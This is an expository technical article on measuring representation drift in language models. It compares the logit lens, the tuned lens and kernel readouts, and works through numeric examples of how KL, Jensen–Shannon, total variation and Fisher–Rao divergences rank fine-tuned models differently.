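# How the choice of divergence shapes conclusions about representation drift in neural networks

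## What is being compared when a network's internal states are said to drift?

Representation drift is change in a neural network's internal states, or in what a researcher can read from those states. It can occur across the layers of one network as it processes an input, or across training as the network's weights change. Researchers often summarize drift with a divergence, a number that compares two probability distributions and equals zero only when they are identical. Several divergences are in common use, and they do not always lead to the same conclusion. A network's internal states are not probability distributions, so researchers have to choose which states to compare and how to convert them into distributions. Some apparent disagreements between divergences come from these choices.

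The networks are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position in the text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These 50,257 probabilities add up to one and form a probability distribution over next tokens.

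Inside, the model works with vectors, that is, lists of numbers. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described the route through a large GPT-2 in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of 1,600 numbers. The vector passes through 48 layers, each of which produces another vector of 1,600 numbers. The vector that the network holds at one layer for one position is a hidden state. A layer does not overwrite the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it:

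h′ = h + F(h)

Here h is the hidden state that enters the layer and h′ is the one that leaves it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) describes the two parts of the update F(h). The attention step draws on other positions in the text, and the feed-forward step works on each position separately.

After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by an output matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

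A network's internal states depend on its weights, which training adjusts. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further on narrower material. The checkpoint they start from is called the base model.

### Three comparisons under one name

The word "drift" covers three comparisons, and they differ in what stays fixed. The fixed side is the reference distribution.

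To compare a layer with the input, a researcher uses a reference distribution that puts nearly all its probability on the token the model has just read, and asks how much information about that token the hidden state still carries. To compare a layer with the final output, the researcher uses the model's own next-token distribution as the reference and asks how much of the prediction has formed by that layer. To compare checkpoints, the researcher runs the same text through two saved copies of the model and asks how far the later one has moved from the earlier, either at the output or at a chosen layer.

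Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Fine-tuning could change every hidden state in a model and still leave its depth curve exactly the same, with each layer as far from the model's final output as before. The numbers are also on different scales. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte of text between 66 fine-tuned models and their base models. Between neighbouring layers of a single model, the median was 3.0 bits per byte, with a standard deviation of 13. This does not mean that one layer alters a model seven times as much as fine-tuning does, because only the fine-tuning figure compares real model outputs. For the layer figure, the researchers converted intermediate hidden states into predictions that no model ever produced.

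### From a vector to a distribution

A divergence compares probability distributions, so hidden states must be converted into distributions before it can be applied. The entries of a hidden state can be negative, need not sum to one, and don't correspond to a set of outcomes. A readout is any rule that turns a hidden state, or a collection of hidden states, into a probability distribution. The model has a built-in readout at its last layer, so researchers can compare the outputs of two checkpoints without choosing one. At any other layer, they have to choose a readout themselves.

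Some similarity measures avoid the problem by comparing the vectors directly. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Canonical correlation finds the linear combinations of two sets of hidden states that correlate most strongly across inputs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely two sets of hidden states match in their pattern of similarities among the inputs. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan et al., 2026), a study of protein language models, uses CKA to compare whole representation spaces and cosine similarity to test whether two vectors for the same protein point in the same direction.

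### The logit lens

The logit lens treats every layer as though it were the last. It takes a hidden state h from somewhere in the network, applies the model's own final normalisation, multiplies by the model's own output matrix W, and applies softmax:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

The readout at an intermediate layer is the prediction the model would make if computation stopped there. When nostalgebraist computed these readouts for GPT-2, the early predictions were usually wrong but often sensible. For a text that broke off at "GPT-3, an aut", intermediate layers ranked "oreceptor" first, and later layers switched to the correct "oregressive".

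The method is not guaranteed to work. *interpreting GPT* describes a hypothetical model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its hidden states at every layer. The model would produce the same text as GPT-2, but its intermediate readouts would be nonsense because the output matrix fits only the last layer's coordinates. The post gives two reasons why real transformers tend to keep one set of coordinates: each layer only adds to what is already there, and weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Models differ in how strongly they show this tendency.

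In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) wrote the model's real logits as W · norm(h + u), where u is the sum of all the updates from later layers, and noted that the logit lens sets u to zero. This works badly on several models. On their sample passage with GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from EleutherAI, the lens gave no interpretable prediction before layer 21, even in a version that keeps the network's last layer. On BLOOM, a large multilingual model, and Meta's OPT 125M, the top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read, the opposite of what nostalgebraist had seen in GPT-2.

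They trace the problem to two causes. First, the later updates may have an average far from zero, which makes zero an arbitrary substitute for them. Second, the distribution of hidden states changes shape with depth. A few dimensions have very high variance at some layers but not others. Even with those dimensions removed, the covariance matrices of two layers (which describe how the dimensions vary together) grow less alike the farther apart the layers are.

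Belrose and colleagues measured the resulting error by averaging the logit-lens readout over a large body of text and comparing it with the average of the model's final output, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. An unbiased lens would score zero. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, KL(final output ‖ logit lens) between these averages was about 4 to 5 bits. Between the average outputs of two separate models, Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B, the divergence was only 0.0068 bits. On a model like GPT-Neo, then, a good part of any measured distance between a layer and the output may be a constant skew toward certain tokens, which has little to do with the text being processed.

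Even where it works, the logit lens throws information away. Normalisation removes the length of the hidden state, so doubling every entry leaves the readout unchanged. Csordás and colleagues observed that hidden states in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B grow rapidly in length with depth, and a logit-lens curve shows none of that growth. Softmax removes any constant added to all the logits. The output matrix loses very little in principle, since tens of thousands of token scores are ordinarily enough to determine a vector of a few thousand numbers. In practice, more is lost by looking only at the probabilities. A feature of the hidden state that rearranges the scores of thousands of very unlikely tokens barely changes the distribution, even if later layers rely on it heavily. *PatchLens* (2026) also warns that information the model uses in later layers may never appear as a top-ranked token.

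### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a repair. Each layer gets its own affine correction, a matrix A and an offset b, which the lens applies before the ordinary logit lens:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(A h + b))

The matrix A re-expresses the hidden state in the coordinates of the last layer, and the offset b stands in for the average of the missing updates. The correction initially changes nothing. Training then adjusts A and b, with the model's weights frozen, to minimise KL(final output ‖ tuned lens), averaged over text, in 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The target is the model's own output because a correction trained on the true next token could learn facts about language that the model lacks.

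On the models they tested, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the text better. Another of their results bears on comparisons between checkpoints. They trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and used its corrections unchanged on Vicuna 13B, a chat model that its developers had fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general web text the borrowed lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than a lens trained on Vicuna. On a set of assistant conversations there was no significant difference. So one lens can often serve both checkpoints, which is a real advantage, because with a fresh lens for each checkpoint the readout changes along with the hidden states and the divergence mixes the two. (An increase of 0.3 bits per byte is not negligible, all the same, next to the median of 0.40 for fine-tuning as a whole.)

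The tuned lens discards whatever does not help to predict the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a Claude model, one of Anthropic's language models, had to work out "Mars" in order to reach the answer "red". The logit lens shows uninterpretable fragments in the lower layers, then "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers. The tuned lens shows "red" from a little over a third of the way up and hardly shows "Mars" at all. It is therefore useful for finding the depth at which the final answer becomes recoverable, but misleading about what the hidden state holds at that depth.

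### How far the depth curve depends on the lens

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the logit and tuned lenses layer by layer on the same model, along with their own Jacobian lens, which replaces the tuned lens's trained correction with the average effect that a small change in the hidden state has on the last layers. In roughly the first third of the network, the three lenses hardly ever rank the same token first, and the divergences between their readouts are high. In later layers, the logit and Jacobian lenses converge, while the tuned lens stays different from both. All three coincide in the last few layers, as expected, because there is almost nothing left to correct by then.

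The tuned lens is closest to the model's final output at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is farthest through most of the network, farther even than the uncorrected logit lens. This ranking does not show which lens is right, because the tuned lens is trained to match the final output. Its curve shows how much of the output an affine map can recover from a layer, while the logit-lens curve shows how close the layer already is to the output without correction. Both are reasonable things to measure, but a gap between the curves depends on the lenses as well as the layer.

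This matters most in the early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of the network, the matrix A barely changes the hidden state, and that removing the offset b reduced the divergence between the tuned-lens and logit-lens readouts to nearly zero. In those layers, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage comes from adding the same vector for every input.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) studied GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, sorting each layer's top-ranked tokens by how common they are in English Wikipedia. Under the tuned lens, more than 75 per cent of the top-ranked tokens at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. They conclude that early layers make statistical guesses, which later layers refine. When the same hidden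 states are read with the logit lens, however, most of the top-ranked tokens in early layers come from outside the thousand most frequent.

Gupta and colleagues regard the logit-lens result as a decoding failure, and they are probably right. It is harder to tell whether the common tokens come from the hidden state or from the lens. Their first check shows that the average probability the tuned lens gives each token matches the model's average output, so the lens does not inflate common tokens. But a lens that ignored the hidden state and always returned the model's average output would also pass this test. For their second check, they trained a lens in which the word "the" carried a thousandth of its usual weight in the loss, and "the" was still very often the top prediction in early layers. This is better evidence, but it concerns a single token and does not separate the contribution of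 the constant b from that of the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues did separate the two, on a different model, and the constant accounted for the difference. Until somebody repeats this on the models that Gupta and colleagues used, the claim that early layers "guess" frequent words is best read as describing early layers and the tuned lens together.

In other studies, the choice between the logit lens and the tuned lens made less difference. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, found the same three phases in GPT-2 Small under both lenses, with accuracy rising by one or two percentage points per layer at first and by five or six at layers 7 to 9. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped one lens for the other on 100 held-out prompts and found no significant effect on its results, though it describes the check as exploratory and used a single random seed. The tuned lens sometimes performs worse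 than the logit lens. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used each lens to choose the layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, at which adding a vector to the hidden state would most change the output. The logit lens found the best layer, or close to it, for four of five task families, while the tuned lens did so for only one. On analogies, the tuned lens chose a layer three layers too early, which gave 8 per cent of the available effect. *LatentLens* (2026) examined hidden states that represent parts of an image and found the tuned lens's readouts less interpretable than the logit lens's in three of four pairings of a language model with an image encoder.

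Only the late part of a depth curve is therefore fairly safe to interpret under either lens. Csordás and colleagues use a logit-lens curve as part of their evidence that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B mainly refines a prediction that has already formed. The curve would be weak evidence by itself, because it comes from ten school mathematics problems and a single lens. But they also skipped layers one at a time and measured the effect on later computation, which requires no lens, and the change appeared at about the same depth. Siji and colleagues used the tuned lens on their protein models when the input was an amino-acid sequence and the logit lens when it included the protein's three-dimensional structure. Both sets of curves fall toward the last layer, but their heights are not comparable because the lens changed along with the input.

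### Histograms and kernels

A simpler readout than a distribution over tokens is a histogram, which sorts a set of numbers from inside the network into bins and treats the share in each bin as a probability. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Rostami, Chen and Hosseini, 2026) uses histograms to decide which parts of a network can stop training. Its method bins Fisher information values, which express how sensitive the model's output is to each weight, rather than hidden states. It takes the logarithm of each value, bins the values from two successive moments of training with the same bin edges, and compares the two histograms. It then freezes groups of weights whose histogram has stopped changing. In SAM2-Tiny, an image-segmentation model, the average drift of the most active layers was eleven times that of the nearly stationary ones.

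A histogram of a hidden state records the values but not which neurons produced them. The hidden states (3, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, −1) have the same histogram, so every divergence between their histograms is zero, yet the vectors are at right angles and could lead to quite different next tokens. Ignoring position is sometimes useful. If a network's neurons are renumbered and the connecting weights are rearranged to match, neither the network's behaviour nor the histogram changes. But the divergence is also zero when the values move and the weights are not rearranged to match. Pooling one neuron's activations over many inputs, instead of many neurons' activations on one input, preserves the neuron's identity but loses which input produced which value and how neurons vary together.

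Kernel-based estimates use whole vectors. Hoyos-Osorio and Sánchez-Giraldo (2023) introduced the representation Jensen–Shannon divergence, in the paper of that name, as a general tool for comparing two sets of samples. It could be applied to the hidden states that two checkpoints produce on many inputs, with one set for each checkpoint. A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two vectors and gives 1 when they are identical. The scores for all pairs within a set, divided by the number of vectors, form a table. The table's eigenvalues are never negative and sum to one, so they can be treated as probabilities. The estimate then compares how spread out the eigenvalues are for the pooled set and for each set separately.

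This comparison requires no vocabulary or output matrix, but its result depends on the choice of kernel. Suppose every hidden state from one checkpoint sits at a single point and every hidden state from the other sits at a different point. The ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is at its maximum, about 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). A narrow kernel that scores the two points as wholly dissimilar gives the same 0.69, while a broad kernel that scores their similarity at 0.9 gives 0.20. Hoyos-Osorio and Sánchez-Giraldo prove that the estimate, computed on the true distributions, cannot exceed the ordinary divergence, so a kernel that is too broad tends to understate drift.

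The kernel estimate also does not take into account which input produced which hidden state. If fine-tuning swapped the hidden states a model produces for two prompts, the set of vectors would be the same before and after, so the estimate would be zero even though both prompts' hidden states had changed. A lens applied to each prompt separately would detect the swap, provided the two hidden states led to different predictions.

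## What does each divergence measure, and when do they disagree?

After a readout produces two probability distributions, a researcher has to choose how to compare them, and an example with three tokens shows that the choice matters. Suppose a base model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.499 and 0.001. One round of fine-tuning produces model A, which gives them 0.60, 0.399 and 0.001, so a tenth of the total probability has moved from the second token to the first. A different round produces model B, which gives them 0.49, 0.489 and 0.021, so the two common tokens have each lost 0.01 and the rare token is 21 times as likely as before.

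A has drifted further than B according to KL(base ‖ model) and total variation, but B has drifted further according to KL(model ‖ base), Jensen–Shannon divergence and Fisher–Rao distance. All five results are correct, because each measures a different kind of difference from the base.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

For two distributions p and q over the same tokens,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

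where the sum runs over the tokens. The logarithm is the log-likelihood ratio of token i, which measures how much one appearance of that token favours p over q as its source. KL(p ‖ q) is the average of this evidence over tokens that really come from p. Grosse (2021), in *Chapter 3*, of a set of lecture notes on neural network training, describes the same quantity as a coding cost: the number of bits wasted by encoding data from one source with a code designed for another. KL(base ‖ A) is 0.0204 nats, so a code built for model A would waste about 0.03 bits on each token that the base model writes.

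KL also determines how quickly a statistical test's error rate falls as the sample grows. Suppose a monitor receives n independent tokens and has to decide whether p or q produced them, with the chance of wrongly rejecting p fixed at, say, 5 per cent. According to Stein's lemma, which Jakšić (2018) covers in *Lectures on Entropy. Part I*, the chance of mistaking q for p then shrinks roughly as e^(−n·KL(p ‖ q)). The rate depends on the order of the arguments. KL(base ‖ B) is 0.0172, so the chance of mistaking B for the base model falls by a factor of a thousand about every 400 tokens. KL(B ‖ base) is 0.0441, so the chance of mistaking the base model for B falls by the same factor about every 160 tokens. The rates differ because B is more likely to produce unusually few rare tokens by chance than the base model is to produce twenty times too many.

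KL has no upper limit. If q gives zero probability to a token that p can produce, KL(p ‖ q) is infinite, because a single appearance of that token would rule q out. A zero in p adds nothing to the sum, because each term is weighted by p. Softmax never returns an exact zero, but histograms and sample counts often contain them. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) recommends Jensen–Shannon divergence for data with small categories partly for this reason.

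KL also violates the triangle inequality, which requires that a direct route never be longer than a detour. Suppose a coin's chance of heads drifts from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.1. With the earlier distribution first each time, the two steps have KL divergences of 0.144 and 0.092, but the divergence from start to finish is 0.511, more than twice their sum. Grosse remarks that KL behaves more like a squared distance than a distance, but its square root violates the inequality too. The square roots for the two steps are 0.379 and 0.304, which add up to 0.683, less than the 0.715 from start to finish. The sum of KL divergences along a series of checkpoints is therefore not an upper limit on the KL divergence between the first and the last.

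### Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

If a fair coin flip decides whether a token is drawn from p or q, JS is the average amount of information that the token gives about the flip. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on more efficient model evaluation, writes JS equivalently as the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the separate ones. (Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how uncertain the next draw is.) A fair coin flip carries one bit, or log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, so JS can't exceed that. It reaches this limit only when p and q have no token in common, so that one token always identifies its source. A token gives an average of 0.0081 bits about whether it came from the base model or B, and 0.0073 bits about whether it came from the base model or A.

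JS is symmetric, and it stays finite when one distribution contains zeros because the midpoint is positive wherever either distribution is. It does not satisfy the triangle inequality. For the drifting coin, JS is 0.034 for the first step and 0.020 for the second, which sum to 0.054, but JS from start to finish is 0.102. √JS is a metric, so it always satisfies the inequality, though only narrowly in this case (0.184 + 0.141 = 0.325, against 0.319).

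Definitions of JS differ by a factor of two. *Fisher Information and Mutual Information Constraints* (2021) adds the two KL terms without halving them, so its values are twice the usual ones and its maximum is 2 log 2.

### Total variation

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of tokens. It is also the smallest share of tokens you would have to replace to turn p's output into q's. This share is 0.10 for model A and 0.02 for model B.

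Total variation is best known as a measure of how well an observer can guess which source a token came from. In the coin-flip game above, the best strategy is to name whichever source makes the token more likely. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes that total variation determines the error of this strategy, and the accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. To tell the base model from A, the observer guesses A on seeing the first token and the base model otherwise, and is right 55 per cent of the time. To tell the base model from B, the observer guesses B only on seeing the rare token, and is right 51 per cent of the time.

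These accuracies are for a single token and change with longer samples. With 100 independent tokens, the best rule distinguishes the base model from A about 84 per cent of the time. For B, the best rule is to guess B if the rare token appears. The token is absent from all 100 with probability 0.905 under the base model and 0.120 under B, so the observer is right about 89 per cent of the time. Total variation therefore puts A further from the base on one token and B further on a hundred. KL ranks A and B the same way at every sample length, because its value for n independent tokens is n times its value for one.

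Total variation is a metric and lies between 0 and 1 when defined with a factor of 1/2. Here too, some authors omit that factor, and the formula in *Transport f divergences* (2025) gives values up to 2.

### Fisher–Rao distance

For next-token distributions, the Fisher–Rao distance is

d(p, q) = 2 arccos Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

a closed form that *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher-Rao Distance* (2023) lists alongside those for many other families of distributions. The formula comes from a change of coordinates. Replace every probability pᵢ by 2√pᵢ. Because the probabilities sum to one, the squares of the new coordinates sum to four, and every distribution becomes a point on a sphere of radius 2. *How Inefficient Is Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) uses this map to derive the distance as the length of the great-circle arc between two points. All coordinates are positive or zero, so the points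 occupy only one corner of the sphere and can be at most a quarter-turn apart. The largest possible distance is therefore π, and distributions that share no token reach it.

The length of the arc reflects how easily p and q can be told apart from a sample. Nielsen (2024), in *Approximation and bounding techniques for the Fisher-Rao distances between parametric statistical models*, defines this distance for general families of distributions as the length of the shortest path, where the Fisher information sets the length of each small piece. Fisher information measures how easily a small change in a distribution can be detected from data. In a sample of n tokens, a step of length 1/√n is about one standard error, roughly the smallest detectable change, so the distance multiplied by √n is the number of just-distinguishable steps between p and q. With 10,000 tokens, model A is about 20 steps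 from the base and model B about 23. Each step corresponds to a much smaller change in probability near zero than in the middle of the range. In a sample of that size, one standard error is 0.005 for a token with probability 0.5, but only 0.0003 for a token with probability 0.001. A rise of 0.02 from a very low starting point therefore covers many steps.

Nielsen traces Fisher–Rao distance to a handwritten note by Harold Hotelling in 1929 and a paper by C. R. Rao in 1945, but it has since been used in neural networks. Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, trained image classifiers to keep their softmax outputs close when someone slightly alters an image to fool them. Measuring closeness by Fisher–Rao distance instead of KL raised accuracy on altered images modestly, by up to roughly 2 per cent.

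The formal properties of the measures, side by side:

| Measure | Range | Symmetric | Triangle inequality | If one side gives a token zero probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p ‖ q) | 0 to ∞ | No | No | Infinite if q is zero where p is positive |
| JS | 0 to log 2 | Yes | For √JS only | Finite |
| TV | 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes | Finite |
| Fisher–Rao | 0 to π | Yes | Yes | Finite |

### Chentsov's theorem

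Authors who favour Fisher–Rao distance often appeal to a theorem of Chentsov. Suppose a developer splits one token of the vocabulary into two interchangeable versions, and a coin flip with the same odds for every model decides which version appears. The list of probabilities gets longer, but an observer can learn no more from the text than before about which model wrote it. A good measure of steps between distributions should therefore give the same lengths before and after the split.

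Straight-line distance between lists of probabilities fails this test. If the token's probability changed by 0.1, it contributed 0.1 to the length before the split. After the split, its two versions each change by 0.05 and together contribute only about 0.07. By Chentsov's theorem, the Fisher information gives the only smooth rule, up to a choice of scale, for measuring lengths and angles of small steps that gives the same results after every change of this kind. More formally, *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) describes the Fisher metric as the only one invariant under all sufficient statistics, which are summaries of data that keep everything relevant to telling the distributions apart. The theorem has several versions, and the one for finite sets of outcomes applies to a vocabulary.

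Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, concludes from Chentsov's theorem that a model's outputs have a privileged geometry, and carries that geometry back to the hidden states. The conclusion is sound for small steps, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer Fisher–Rao distance to other measures, such as JS, when two distributions are far apart. Like Fisher–Rao distance, KL, JS and total variation keep the same value when a developer splits a token. KL and JS are consistent with the theorem because they reduce to the Fisher rule for small steps. The theorem does not cover total variation, because total variation does not measure small steps by a smooth squared length.

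### Small changes

When every probability changes by only a small fraction of itself, most of the disagreement disappears. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, expands each term of the KL sum:

pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ) ≈ (pᵢ − qᵢ) + (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / (2pᵢ)

The differences pᵢ − qᵢ add up to zero, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. This leaves

KL(p ‖ q) ≈ ½ Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ

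The sum on the right is the χ² divergence. To the same order, it is also the squared Fisher–Rao distance d², since a small change in pᵢ moves the coordinate 2√pᵢ by about (qᵢ − pᵢ)/√pᵢ. So KL ≈ d²/2, and swapping the arguments makes no difference at this order. JS is about d²/8, because each distribution is about d/2 from the midpoint and its KL divergence to the midpoint is about (d/2)²/2, and JS is the average of these two divergences.

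Model A fits these formulas closely. Its Fisher–Rao distance from the base is d = 0.2015, so d²/2 = 0.0203, which lies between the two KL values of 0.0204 and 0.0202. The predicted JS, d²/8 = 0.00507, matches the true value to three significant figures. In the units used here, d²/8 is also an upper bound on JS for changes of any size. *Topological Data Analysis in Information Space* (2019) derives this bound from the fact that √JS is a metric, so the √JS between two distributions is never more than the sum of √JS over small steps along a path between them.

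The agreement extends to all f-divergences, which have the form Σ qᵢ f(pᵢ/qᵢ) for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. *On f-Divergences* (2018) gives conditions under which the ratio of such a divergence to χ² approaches half the second derivative of f at 1. This second derivative is 1 for KL and ¼ for JS, which recovers the factors of ½ and ⅛. *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) adds that every f-divergence with a positive second derivative at 1 is locally symmetric. For small changes, JS, Fisher–Rao distance and both directions of KL therefore rank models the same way, except where two models are so nearly tied that higher-order terms determine their order.

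Total variation also belongs to the family, but its function, ½|u − 1|, has a corner at u = 1, where the rule needs a second derivative. It can therefore disagree with the others about which of two changes is larger, however small both changes are. Moving 0.002 of probability from the second token to the first in the same base model gives a total variation of 0.002 and a KL of about 0.000008, with its arguments in either order. Moving 0.0002 from the first token to the rare one gives a total variation ten times smaller, but a KL more than twice as large, at about 0.000018. The two measures would still disagree if both changes were shrunk by the same factor.

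These formulas assume that the ratio qᵢ/pᵢ is close to 1 for every token, but as Amos points out, a small KL divergence does not bound every ratio. Model B's KL divergence from the base is 0.0172 nats in one direction and 0.0441 in the other, yet one of its ratios is 21. Its d²/2 is 0.0259, which is not a good approximation of either KL value. Half its χ² divergence from the base is 0.20, more than four times the larger KL value and nearly twelve times the smaller.

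*CPGD* (2025), which proposes a reinforcement-learning method for language models, observes that the two directions of KL often lead to similar results in training, because the ratios of new to old probabilities usually stay close to one between consecutive updates. This is good evidence about consecutive updates, but the two directions may differ more between a finished model and its base model, because the ratios can multiply over thousands of updates.

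### Why models A and B change places

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Further from the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(base ‖ model) | 0.0204 | 0.0172 | A |
| KL(model ‖ base) | 0.0202 | 0.0441 | B |
| JS | 0.00507 | 0.00564 | B |
| TV | 0.10 | 0.02 | A |
| Fisher–Rao | 0.201 | 0.228 | B |

The separate terms of the KL sums show where the reversals come from, but they need some rearranging first. The raw terms of KL(base ‖ B) are 0.0101, 0.0101 and −0.0030. It looks as though the common tokens produced the divergence and the rare one reduced it, when in fact the common tokens hardly changed. Amos adds qᵢ − pᵢ to each term, in order to avoid rounding errors. This leaves the total as it was, because the additions sum to zero, and it makes every term positive or zero. The same device makes the terms readable. (The terms of JS need no such treatment once the two halves are combined for each token.)

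| | First token | Second token | Rare token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(base ‖ A) | 0.0088 | 0.0116 | 0 | 0.0204 |
| KL(base ‖ B) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0170 | 0.0172 |
| KL(A ‖ base) | 0.0094 | 0.0108 | 0 | 0.0202 |
| KL(B ‖ base) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0439 | 0.0441 |
| JS(base, A) | 0.0023 | 0.0028 | 0 | 0.0051 |
| JS(base, B) | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |

Almost all of B's divergence comes from the rare token's rise in probability, in both directions of KL and in JS. The token's log ratio has the same size in both directions of KL, log 21 = 3.04, but each direction weights it by a different probability. KL(B ‖ base) uses B's probability for the token, 0.021. KL(base ‖ B) uses the base model's probability, 0.001, so the rise registers mainly through the loss of about 2 per cent in the probability of all other tokens.

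In general, if a model moves a share ε of its probability onto new tokens and takes it proportionally from all the others, KL(base ‖ model) cannot exceed −log(1 − ε), however little probability the base model gave the new tokens. For a 2 per cent share, this limit is 0.0202 nats. KL(model ‖ base) has no such limit. Suppose the base model had given the rare token a probability of one in a million and the second token the remainder, with B unchanged. KL(base ‖ B) would rise only to 0.021, but KL(B ‖ base) would rise to 0.19.

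The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a training penalty of the form KL(model ‖ reference) is large when the new model puts substantial probability where the reference puts little. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the penalty in the other direction, KL(reference ‖ model), which is large when the model gives low probability to outputs that are likely under the reference. Roughly, the first penalty is sensitive to behaviour the model has gained and the second to behaviour it has lost.

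Total variation ranks A first because it measures how much probability moved, regardless of the tokens' initial probabilities. A move of 0.10 between common tokens counts five times as much as a move of 0.02 onto a rare one, and the smaller move would count the same if the rare token had started at 0.3.

JS and Fisher–Rao distance are only 11 and 13 per cent larger for B than for A, whereas KL(model ‖ base) is more than twice as large. JS compares the rare token's new probability, 0.021, with the midpoint of its old and new probabilities, 0.011, which gives a log ratio of 0.65, compared with 3.04 in KL. Fisher–Rao distance depends on the square roots of the probabilities. The rare token's square root rises by 0.113, from 0.032 to 0.145. In A, the common tokens' square roots change by 0.067 and 0.075, which combine to 0.101 (the square root of the sum of their squares). Both measures give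 extra weight to rare tokens, but much less than KL(model ‖ base) does. If the shift between the common tokens in A had been slightly larger, both would have ranked A first.

Total variation does not determine JS closely enough to rule out such reversals. In the normalisation used here, the inequalities in *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) become TV²/2 ≤ JS ≤ TV · log 2. JS can therefore be anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.0139 when total variation is 0.02, and anywhere from 0.005 to 0.069 when it is 0.10. Model A's JS is almost at the bottom of its range because the model's change is spread over common tokens, while Model B's is far above the bottom of its range.

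Adding the two directions of KL is a common compromise. Companies that monitor data in production call the sum the Population Stability Index and, according to Ba, conventionally treat values below 0.10 as "little change". The index is 0.041 for model A and 0.061 for model B, so B has moved more, but both are below the threshold. The larger direction dominates the sum, so the index mostly reflects KL(model ‖ base) in this example. Ba objects to the thresholds because their error rates depend on the number of categories and the sample sizes.

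### Saturation

Bounded measures also disagree with KL because they cannot grow past a fixed limit. Suppose a new base model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Model C lowers the third token's probability to one in a billion and splits the rest evenly between the other two. Model D keeps the third token at 0.02 and gives the other two 0.69 and 0.29.

| Measure | Model C | Model D |
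|---|---|---|
| KL(base ‖ model) | 0.316 | 0.089 |
| KL(model ‖ base) | 0.020 | 0.084 |
| JS | 0.0070 | 0.0215 |
| TV | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Fisher–Rao | 0.28 | 0.42 |

C has moved more than three times as far as D by KL(base ‖ model), but D has moved further by every other measure. If C's probability for the third token fell from one in a billion to one in a billion billion, KL(base ‖ C) would more than double, to 0.73, while the other four numbers would hardly change. *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) attributes this sensitivity to the ratio p/q, which grows without limit as q approaches zero while p stays positive. In JS, the midpoint is always at least half the base model's probability, so the base model's log ratio for a token cannot exceed log 2. Total variation and Fisher–Rao distance would hardly change because the token's probability is already close to zero and can't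 fall much further.

All the bounded measures in this example are far below their maximum values. But saturation happens token by token, so a low total doesn't show that a measure still responds to what it is supposed to track. Whether this is a defect depends on the question. For someone reading samples from C, a token with a probability of one in a billion is effectively absent, and reducing it further makes no difference. But a researcher who wants to know whether fine-tuning is still pushing the token's logit down needs a measure that responds to that reduction, and of the five, only KL(base ‖ model) does.

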